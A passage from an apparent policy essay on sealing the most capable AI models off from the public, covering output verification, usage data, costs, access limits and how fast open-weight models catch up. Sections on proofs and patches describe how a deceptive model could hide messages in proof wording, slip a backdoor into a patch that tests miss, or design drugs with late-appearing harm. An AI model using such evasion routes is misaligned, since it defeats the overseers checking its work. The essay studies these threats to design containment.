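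Lean also cannot show how a model found a proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. People outside a permanently sealed site could check the model's theorems, but they could not use the model to replicate the results, so they would have to rely on the operators' account of how capable it was.

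A correct proof can still be dangerous. A theorem that showed how to factor very large numbers quickly could let attackers break some of the encryption that protects bank transfers. The proof would pass the checker because the mathematics was right, so the site would also need people to decide whether to publish the result.

A proof could even carry a hidden message. There are many ways to write the same valid argument, and a model might encode a message in choices such as variable names. A thousand free choices between two options could carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a sentence or a password. Operators could remove most of the hidden message by converting every proof to a standard form. They could keep all of it from getting out by releasing only the theorem and the checker's verdict, without the proof.

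### A software patch

A patch is a change to an existing program, often to repair a security flaw. Patches for widely used software, like those OpenAI contributed to Linux after its red-teaming, could be among the most valuable things a sealed site produces. They are also fairly easy to check in part. Engineers can confirm that the old attack no longer works, run the program's usual tests, and read the changed lines. For some small components, they can prove that the new code meets a precise specification.

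A patch that repairs one flaw can introduce another. Suppose a model adds a hidden condition that makes a program skip its password check when two 64-bit numbers have particular values. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, so a computer trying a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the right one.

A reviewer could still find the condition by reading the code, and site rules can make this easier. Operators could reject any patch too long or complicated for two engineers to explain line by line. They could also release only a description of the flaw and have engineers outside the site write the repair. That would keep the model's code out of the finished program, though the description might still steer the engineers towards a bad design. These rules work best for small repairs. A company that wanted a whole new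 operating system could not review it this closely without losing much of the time it had hoped to save.

Even a flawless patch reveals the old program's weakness to anyone who studies it, and attackers can exploit that weakness during the weeks many users take to install the update. The site might have to give hospitals and power companies the patch before publishing it, which means trusting more people to keep the weakness secret.

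### A drug design

Drugs show the limits of this approach more clearly because no computer can yet predict everything a new molecule will do in the body. A model might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but testing it would take years. Chemists would make the molecule and confirm its structure, and researchers would then test it on cells and animals before giving it to people. This process works reasonably well for drugs that human chemists invent, and most of it would work the same way for drugs that a model invents.

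Drug trials show only that certain harms are rare among the people tested while the trial lasts. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Among ten million patients, that would mean up to 10,000 cases. A three-year trial would also miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

Regulators accept these uncertainties with ordinary drugs partly because nobody designed the side effects to escape notice. A model with harmful goals might choose a molecule because its harmful effects appear late. Nobody has shown that a model could do this, and it would surely be much harder than designing a drug that works. But drug trials were not designed to detect deliberately hidden harm, so a good safety record with drugs designed by people is weaker evidence about drugs designed by a deceptive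 model.

The kind of drug also affects how bad a mistake could become. A faulty tablet harms only people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it, but a treatment based on a virus that can spread between people might be impossible to withdraw. A site could therefore allow simple molecules out for testing and block anything that can copy itself, whatever benefits the model's output describes. This would rule out some useful treatments, but nobody would have to judge whether a particular virus was safe.

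An explanation of how a safe drug works can contain dangerous information. To explain why a molecule blocks a nerve signal, the model may have to describe how a similar one would stop a person's breathing. The site could release the structure and withhold the explanation, but doctors and regulators would then have less information about the drug.

### Advice

Much of what people would want from the most capable models is advice they couldn't test before acting on it. A finance minister might ask whether to let a bank fail, or a general might ask whether a rival is bluffing. They could check the facts in the answer, but not whether it was the best advice available or what the model had left out. A model could greatly influence their decisions using only true statements. By the time events showed whether the advice had been good, the minister might have followed the model's advice many times.

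A site that blocked anything it could not verify would have to refuse these questions. Ministers and generals are also the people most likely to have a say in the site's rules.

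## Whether the strongest models can be disconnected without losing everyday usefulness

Most chatbot users want help with ordinary tasks, such as writing a covering letter or helping with a child's homework, and don't need the strongest model for them. This is the main reason to believe premise 4, that society would keep most of AI's benefit from weaker models. Data on everyday use mostly support the premise. But these data count messages, and a growing number of people give agents tasks that would take a skilled person a whole day. Those people would probably lose a good deal more if they were limited to weaker models.

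### What people ask chatbots to do

OpenAI publishes monthly figures, called Signals, on how people use ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, the company samples a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts, and an automated system sorts them by subject. In September 2026, 28.1 per cent of the messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice. Another 21.4 per cent were about writing, and 20.2 per cent were requests for information. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts coding help at only 4.6 per cent.

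A weaker model could probably do most everyday tasks nearly as well. In 2025 OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to improve existing text, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken* ("How people really use ChatGPT"). OpenAI researchers also sorted more than 800,000 work messages from American users. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports that 61.5 per cent of these were about writing emails, summarising text or arranging meetings.

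People also got a lot out of much weaker models in the past. Welingelichte Kringen, a Dutch news site, gives an estimate of $97 billion for the American consumer surplus in 2024, the value people received from the models beyond what they paid. The best models that year were far weaker than those a two-tier policy would leave in general use today. Still, the estimate doesn't show how much today's users would miss the newest models, because they may have found uses that the older ones couldn't handle.

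It is harder to say how many requests need live information. Signals counts questions about facts, products and recipes as seeking information. A two-year-old recipe still works, but a price or train time that old may be wrong. Some practical guidance, such as advice on applying for a visa, also needs current information. The share of messages seeking information rose from 16.7 per cent in July 2024 to 20.2 per cent in September 2026. Among work messages, the share stayed between 10.7 and 12.1 per cent for two years, then reached 15.2 per cent in September. People may be coming to rely more on up-to-date answers, though two months of data are weak evidence.

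These shares also depend on how OpenAI draws its samples. The 2025 study put information-seeking at 24 per cent of use by mid-year, whereas Signals gives 18.3 per cent for June 2025, even though both sorted messages using the same instructions. Policy decisions shouldn't rely much on a difference of a few points between categories.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, programming made up 36 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude in 2025, against 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. The two companies may count usage differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that programmers would notice a two-tier policy more than most people.

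### Agents and long tasks

Data on personal ChatGPT accounts leave out much of the most demanding work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its consumer figures understate use at work and in education. These figures exclude the company's business and education products and Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex separately in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development, where Codex started. Each week, more than a tenth of users had three or more agents working at once at some point. Over the same months, there was a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours.

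Counting messages gives long agent tasks very little weight. Suppose somebody sends 100 messages in a month. Ninety-nine of them save five minutes each, and the other one gives an agent a task that would have taken eight hours. The agent's task is 1 per cent of the messages but about half of the time saved.

That example assumes the agent's work is good, which the usage data can't show. The Next Web points out that no independent party has verified OpenAI's figures and that people may spend much of the time they save checking and testing. Several of the researchers also work for OpenAI, which sells Codex. The study of 800,000 work messages has a similar weakness, since it did not measure whether anyone used the results.

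A stronger model is also likely to help most on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the task on about 37 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes on only about 13 per cent. Somebody who wanted a single paragraph would hardly notice the difference, but the stronger model would finish a day's work almost three times as often. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

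The jobs that need a strong model are also hard to list in advance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) presents data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities made up an average of 56.0 per cent of work messages in early 2025 and 51.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. People are slowly bringing more unusual work to ChatGPT, and officials who set the line between tiers would know less about what that work requires.

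### What each kind of disconnection would take away

An operator could cut the strongest models off from the internet but still let the public send them questions. Or it could deny the public any access to those models and leave weaker ones online, as the two-tier policy would. The table gives a rough idea of which everyday uses would remain in each case.

| Use | What it mostly needs | If the top tier loses internet access but stays public | If the public loses the top tier |
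|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a letter, learning algebra | A reasonably capable model | Almost no change | Little change |
| Checking a price or a train time | Live information | The top model can't do it, but a weaker connected one can | Almost no change |
| Booking a trip, paying a bill | The power to act online | A weaker connected model has to do it | Perhaps more mistakes |
| Rewriting a large program | Reliability over many steps | Possible on a copy of the program | More failures and more human work |
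| Attacking an unsolved research problem | Top-tier ability | Mostly survives | Lost, except for results that the sealed site releases |

In the first case, the public would lose little, because most tasks that need the internet don't need the strongest model. A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI uses for training, would be less useful to a customer, who can't buy a ticket from a saved page. But a cheaper model with internet access could buy the ticket after the stronger one had planned the trip.

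The first arrangement mainly restricts what the model itself can do over a network. It does little to prevent misuse by the public or theft of the weights.

The two-tier policy deals with more of the dangers, and its losses are mostly in the last two rows of the table. A sealed site could reduce those losses by working on important problems and releasing the results. A chemist who wants one promising molecule can wait a month for it, but a programmer who makes fifty small changes a day, and tries each on a running system before deciding on the next, can't wait for someone to review every change. The programmer's company might also refuse to send its code to the site.

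### How close the next tier comes

How much the public would lose depends on the gap between the best isolated model and the best public one. In late September 2026 that gap could have been very small. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many test results into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 56. If a government had isolated only Opus, the public would have kept a model that scored about 97 per cent as high.

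OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own models, saying that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but even a somewhat weaker model could be a good substitute at that price. If Astra solved a certain kind of problem half the time and Sol solved it 40 per cent of the time, five independent attempts by Sol would cost about as much as one by Astra, and at least one would succeed about 92 per cent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also needs a way to recognise the right answer, so repeated attempts work best for problems such as finding a bug that a test can confirm.

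If the gap is small, isolation takes little away from the public, but it is also less useful because criminals keep nearly everything too. An attacker could buy five attempts by Sol as easily as anyone else, and an attacker trying to break into a computer knows at once which attempt has worked. If the gap is large, isolation withholds some very dangerous abilities from the public, along with much of the help that people wanted from AI.

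This dilemma is serious, but it assumes that usefulness and danger rise together as models improve, which may be false. Most everyday uses have a ceiling. Once a model can write a clear letter to a landlord, doubling its capability will not make the letter twice as good. A long cyberattack has no such ceiling, and small gains in reliability at each step can make a hopeless plan workable. Isolating the most capable models could therefore remove much of the danger while barely affecting people who use AI only for everyday tasks. The loss would fall on people with long, difficult tasks, for whom the same small gains matter just as much.

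Two models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in one ability. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and two models do equally well on nine of them. If one scores 20 points lower on the tenth, the overall gap is only two points. Isolating the stronger model could achieve a lot if the tenth test measures skill at designing viruses, but would achieve nothing if it measures skill at chess. An official therefore can't judge from the index alone whether isolating Opus 5.5 would have been worthwhile. Somebody would have to compare the two models, with their safeguards removed, on the abilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

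A government could also widen the gap deliberately by isolating Sonnet, Sol and comparable models as well as the leaders. That would restrict more of the dangerous abilities, but it would also take away tools that millions of people already use at work. They would know much better what they were missing than people who had never had access to the top tier.

### Disconnected models in use

Scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories already work with a disconnected model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share. OpenAI hoped its models would help with work on disease, energy, protecting the power grid and basic physics. For work on nuclear security,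 it promised to review proposed uses selectively and to provide safety advice from researchers with security clearances.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, but scientists can use the model from their desktops much as other people use a chatbot. A newer model would presumably have to be carried in by hand too.

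Los Alamos first used Venado for a wide range of science, then moved it to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running there. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The weapons programme also uses Venado to simulate how a warhead would behave under unusual stress, since the United States no longer conducts live nuclear tests.

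Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on it. This is one manager's impression, and the laboratory has good reason to speak well of the project, but it is still decent evidence that specialists can get a lot of use out of a model with no internet access. However, these specialists are unusually easy to serve because they were used to closed networks, which already held much of the information they needed.

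Vox reports that moving Venado to the classified network cut off a number of scientific projects. This was one of the main reasons the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. The isolated model also soon fell behind. On 28 August the laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public earlier that month.

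A stronger model wouldn't solve every problem at these laboratories either. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads an AI project at Sandia, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often fall short on the laboratories' questions because their developers had no access to the restricted data. The three laboratories have therefore built a prototype of a shared model. Each trains a copy on its own data and shares only the updated weights, which software then averages into a single model. A sealed site for top-tier models might face the same difficulty if hospitals or companies were unwilling to send in their data, because even an extremely capable model could have very little information about their particular problems.

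We can also learn little from Los Alamos about containing a dangerous model, because OpenAI was selling o3 to the public at the time and the closed network was meant to protect the laboratory's secrets. Cloud companies sell air-gapped versions of their services for much the same reason, mostly to governments and to firms that handle sensitive data. The customer gets a copy of the software on a separate network, and somebody has to bring in each update.

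Even systems without an air gap can be slow to receive new models. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's internal AI platform, which serves three million military and civilian staff (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the service opened on 31 August, nearly seven months later, after months of security testing and only for unclassified work.

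Other government users did much better. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by 4 August they could use OpenAI's latest GPT-5.6 models through a business version of ChatGPT. That service was already authorised under FedRAMP, the American government's scheme for approving cloud services. This suggests that updating an approved service is much faster than getting a new one approved, although a cautious site might want to test every new model from scratch. A sealed site built to RAND's design, with software that rarely changes, would probably fare more like the Pentagon.

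So far, people on closed networks have tended to use older models than the public. The two-tier policy would have to reverse this by sending the newest models to the sealed sites first, where staff would have to work with them before anyone had much experience of how they behave. At Los Alamos, by contrast, OpenAI's models already had a large number of ordinary users, who could find many of the faults.

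### What isolation costs a developer

Most researchers who build frontier models do not work in the buildings that hold the chips. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that cutting these data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live in them, "in Iowa or anywhere else in the world" (quoted in French in Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*). According to InfoCom, he also doubted whether the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

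OpenAI has avoided the problem for now by isolating the models but not the researchers. Clubic reports that OpenAI's staff still steer experiments remotely. This keeps most of the convenience of a connected data centre, but also some of the connections that OpenAI's own red teams exploited. Adler's objection applies in full only to a company that removes those connections too.

Besides the expense, moving the researchers into the sealed building would slow the work of their AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now do more than three days' worth of research for each day its human researchers work. The agents could keep running inside a sealed building, but they would sometimes need a decision from a person. Suppose an agent needs one after every four hours of work. If researchers can answer remotely at any hour, the agent can finish six rounds a day. If they can answer only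 from inside the building, between nine and five, it finishes three, because the round that ends at nine in the evening has to wait until morning. The company could hire a night shift, though it might struggle to persuade such sought-after researchers to work nights on site.

Whether slower research is a drawback depends on how fast one thinks AI should advance. When OpenAI published its figures on research speed, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might support a rule simply because it halved the speed of frontier research. A single company that accepted the delay would fall behind its competitors, which is probably what Adler had in mind. If every developer had to accept it, none would fall behind, but society would get new medicines and other inventions later.

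Developers have some financial reasons to improve their isolation, since failures are expensive too. Experts told Fortune in August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Even the higher figure is only 1.5 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. OpenAI's total losses must have been larger, because it also had to rebuild its defences and pause some of its training. Still, losses of this size seem unlikely to persuade a company to move its researchers to Iowa.

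Lost revenue could matter much more. The sealed site described earlier, which is allowed to send out a gigabyte a day, could sell about 250,000 short answers a day, or about 91 million a year. To recover a billion dollars in training costs in a year, it would have to charge roughly $11 per answer, before paying for chips, electricity or guards. A service that gave 1.2 billion answers a day could recover the same amount in a year by charging less than a quarter of a cent per answer.

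A drug company with a difficult question about a molecule could easily afford eleven dollars for an answer, and might happily pay a thousand times more. But few schoolchildren would pay eleven dollars for help with algebra, and a programmer's agent might need hundreds of answers to finish one task. The site would therefore have to depend on a few rich customers or public money. Investors who expected to sell the strongest models to everyone might also decline to fund the next one, which would slow frontier development even if no law required it.

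A developer could make up some of the loss by using its isolated model to improve the weaker ones it sells. This would benefit both the public and the company, but it would also bring the public models closer to the level of capability that the policy was supposed to isolate.

### Limiting who may use a capability

AI companies already have a cheaper way to keep dangerous abilities from the public, which is to leave the model online and control who can use which functions. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while OpenAI lets a small group of approved testers use the model's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between Claude Fable 5.1, its general product, and Claude Mythos 5.1.

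An earlier model, Mythos Preview, shows how this can work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups.

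There was a good case for keeping this model away from the public. An anonymous American official told the Associated Press that it had identified weaknesses in sensitive government computer systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said at a hearing in June that it had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner's claim is the more serious, since breaking into a system is harder than finding a weakness in it, but either would be a reason to choose the model's users carefully.

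Restricting who can use a model preserves much more of its everyday usefulness than isolating it. Approved organisations can use it from their own offices and connect it to their own systems, and the developer can keep selling a restricted version to everyone else. The public loses only the functions the developer blocks. An official worried about one dangerous ability, such as the one measured by the tenth test in the earlier example, could restrict that ability and leave the other nine available.

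The developer can also withdraw access quickly because users never hold the weights. By late June the American government had limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and Blaze News reports that Anthropic temporarily disabled the model as a result. The ability to do this would be reassuring in an emergency, but a sudden shutdown would be a problem for a hospital or bank that had come to depend on the model as quickly as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

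The main weakness of this approach is that it leaves the dangerous ability in the model. If the public version runs on the same weights and has only been trained to refuse, or has a filter in front of it, anyone who gets past the refusals or the filter gets the ability. Under a two-tier policy, the public would use a different, weaker model that lacks it. Filters also hinder some harmless users. A network engineer who wants to test her own company's defences may send the same request as a criminal, and the developer has to refuse both or find out who they are.

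Limiting access to approved users also does nothing to stop a spy from stealing the weights, or an agent from attacking someone else's servers during a legitimate task. In the made-up example with 100 units of catastrophic risk, misuse by the public accounted for 30. If restricted access prevented two-thirds of that misuse and affected nothing else, it would remove 20 units, compared with 62 for isolation. That might reasonably be enough for someone who worries mostly about criminals using chatbots, since the public would give up so little, but it would barely help someone who worries mostly about theft or escape.

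## How long a line between isolated and public models can hold

Premise 5 is that the line between tiers lasts long enough to matter. In 2026 the best freely downloadable models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones on most measures. Whether that lead is worth having depends on how officials draw the line and what people do with the time.

### Three ways to draw the line

Officials could define the top tier by the amount of computation used to train a model, the dangerous things it can do in tests, or its rank against other models.

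Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers can estimate it before the run starts, and inspectors can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. A line based on training compute is therefore the easiest to enforce, but compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also estimates models' training compute where it can.

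| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

A line at 10²⁵ training operations would isolate the 2023 version of GPT-4 but let anyone run Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 to reach a similar score. Epoch labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but its Grok 4 figure would have to be 50 times too high for that model to fall below the line.

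Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closer to measuring what the policy is meant to control, but a model has to be trained before it can be tested, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking task each model could handle, in human working time. GPT-5.3 Codex handled 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. If the line were at five hours, the model's tier would depend on the testers' token budget. Tests also miss whatever they weren't designed to measure, so a model that is mediocre at hacking could pass a cyber test and still be very good at designing biological viruses. Barnett thinks such gaps make it hard to set clear red lines.

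A fixed capability line also covers more models every year. The ECI shows how quickly this happens, though it measures general ability rather than danger. If a government had decided in August 2025 to isolate every model scoring 150 or more on the ECI, GPT-5 would have been the only one. By the end of May 2026, Epoch's data included at least 17 more, from six companies. One of them, Kimi K2.6, was open-weight, so the government could no longer have isolated it.

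Officials could avoid this growth by ranking models and isolating only the top few, such as the top three. The public would then always have the fourth-best model, however dangerous it was. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its hacking ability, would have come out of isolation as soon as three stronger models existed, even though it could still break into a hospital's computers just as well. The rule would also give developers a reason to hurry, because a company could get its old model released for sale by building a better one. Officials would also have to isolate three models even in a year when none was dangerous.

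A capability line seems the best of these options, with compute used to flag early which models to test. But it commits the government to isolating more and more models, including those of companies that have only just caught up.

### How fast others catch up

Open-weight models give the clearest evidence, because no policy can withdraw them once people have copies. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag looks longer when measured by one leading company's rate of progress.

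For catastrophic risk, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

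One of the longer tests simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GLM-5.2, which came out about two months after Mythos Preview, typically stalled at around step 11. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also warns against using its figures to predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The simulated networks have no defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-guarded company.

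Other estimates of open models' lag in hacking are similar. Lyptus put it at 5.7 months, and in October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

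But leads can shrink quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, though these did not specifically test hacking. In November the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Nearly free Chinese AI models rival the top American ones") reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder network, the scores were 27 and 21 out of 31.

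All these lags start when a company releases its model, but a sealed site would have the model earlier. If a developer finished a model three months before its normal release, a four-month lag would give defenders at the site a seven-month lead.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Competitors catch up partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then:

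compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations needed to reach the same capability falls threefold a year, it will be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three years, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many, if it falls sixfold a year.

Nobody knows the rate precisely, and Barnett reports a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the run would need only 2.3 × 10²¹ operations after three years, 8,000 times fewer than at threefold. An official who sets a compute line today therefore can't know how capable a model just below it will be by the end of the decade.

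Progress also comes in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such discovery could let many developers cross a capability line with little warning.

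Running a model of a given capability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone who wanted a model that hacks as well as last year's best might therefore not need a data centre or a company's permission.

More efficient training does not obviously explain lags as short as those of 2026. With a constant budget, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 25 months to catch up if training efficiency tripled each year, or about 15 months if it rose sixfold each year. Growing budgets account for some of the difference, and developers can also learn directly from the leader's model.

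### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts a weaker model's weights until it produces similar ones. The company that built the strong model has already paid for the trial and error that taught it to answer well, so the developer copying it can avoid much of that expense.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, on what it admits is patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights, distilled from R1 by training on its answers, scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 per cent. Small models can't learn everything a larger model could teach them, and distilled models may do better on well-known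 tests than on real work. Epoch therefore doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

Isolation limits distillation because competitors can't query a model they can't reach. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. The lags of 2026 arose when anybody could buy answers from most of the leading models. If the best models had been isolated, the lags would probably have been longer, possibly much longer, though nobody has a good estimate.

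The cap on outgoing data described earlier would not by itself prevent distillation. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 GB, which a site limited to a gigabyte a day could send out in 16 days. So the operators would have to watch who receives the answers and make sure that no customer collects them for a competitor. They would also have to be careful about using the isolated model to improve the public one, since competitors could then distil the public model and get some of the benefit.

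Isolation is much less effective at stopping the spread of ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade a competitor to spend money on it, and a sealed site that published many remarkable results would reveal what its model could do.

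### What the months are for

Even a lag of a few months between isolated and public models has real value if defenders use it as the "adaptation buffer" described earlier. If the lag holds steady, defenders also get a new head start with each new model.

Defenders have finished securing software only when the repairs are running on the computers that matter. Suppose they need one month to find the serious flaws in a widely used program, two months to write and test repairs, and two more to get most users to install them. They would finish in five months, which is soon enough if the lag is seven months but too late if it is four. The figures are made up, but they show why the difference between the published estimates matters.

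Early access seems to help companies find flaws. Mediafax quotes a post about a study of 13 large companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access, and about 40 per cent more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been unusually well prepared to use the model. The study counted the flaws they disclosed but did not show how many users had installed the repairs.

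The later steps may be harder to speed up. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A project that publishes its repairs early therefore needs to deliver them very quickly. So many critical flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency security teams were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, but if these teams are already at their limit, a longer head start would mostly add to their list of flaws. Companies would have to hire more people to make and install repairs, or automate more of the work.

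Other defences take longer. A government that feared an engineered disease might want to stockpile protective equipment and build factories that could quickly switch to a new vaccine, which it could hardly do in six months. Scher and colleagues argue that defenders may never catch up with some threats, possibly including biological weapons, because attack is so much cheaper than defence. Delay would then only postpone the harm, unless governments used it to agree on rules that keep the capability from spreading and brought them into force before the next developer crossed the line.

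### One company's restraint and a rule for everyone

When a single company isolates its model, the delay lasts only as long as its lead over the next developer. Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview was short. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026, and that model could also complete the 32-step attack. OpenAI could at least monitor its customers and ban those who misused the model, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

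A rule that binds several developers lasts as long as their lead over the best developer outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before others caught up. These estimates are for a pause in development, but much the same reasoning applies to isolation. If every leading American company isolated its best models, the public would get similar ones when Chinese developers caught up and published their models' weights.

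Present arrangements are far from binding everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai planned to withhold the model's weights for roughly two weeks after launch because of the cybersecurity risk. This was responsible, but two weeks is much too short for most repairs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models and apparently no open-source ones, although developers can withdraw only closed models after release.

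### MIRI's alternative: halting the advance

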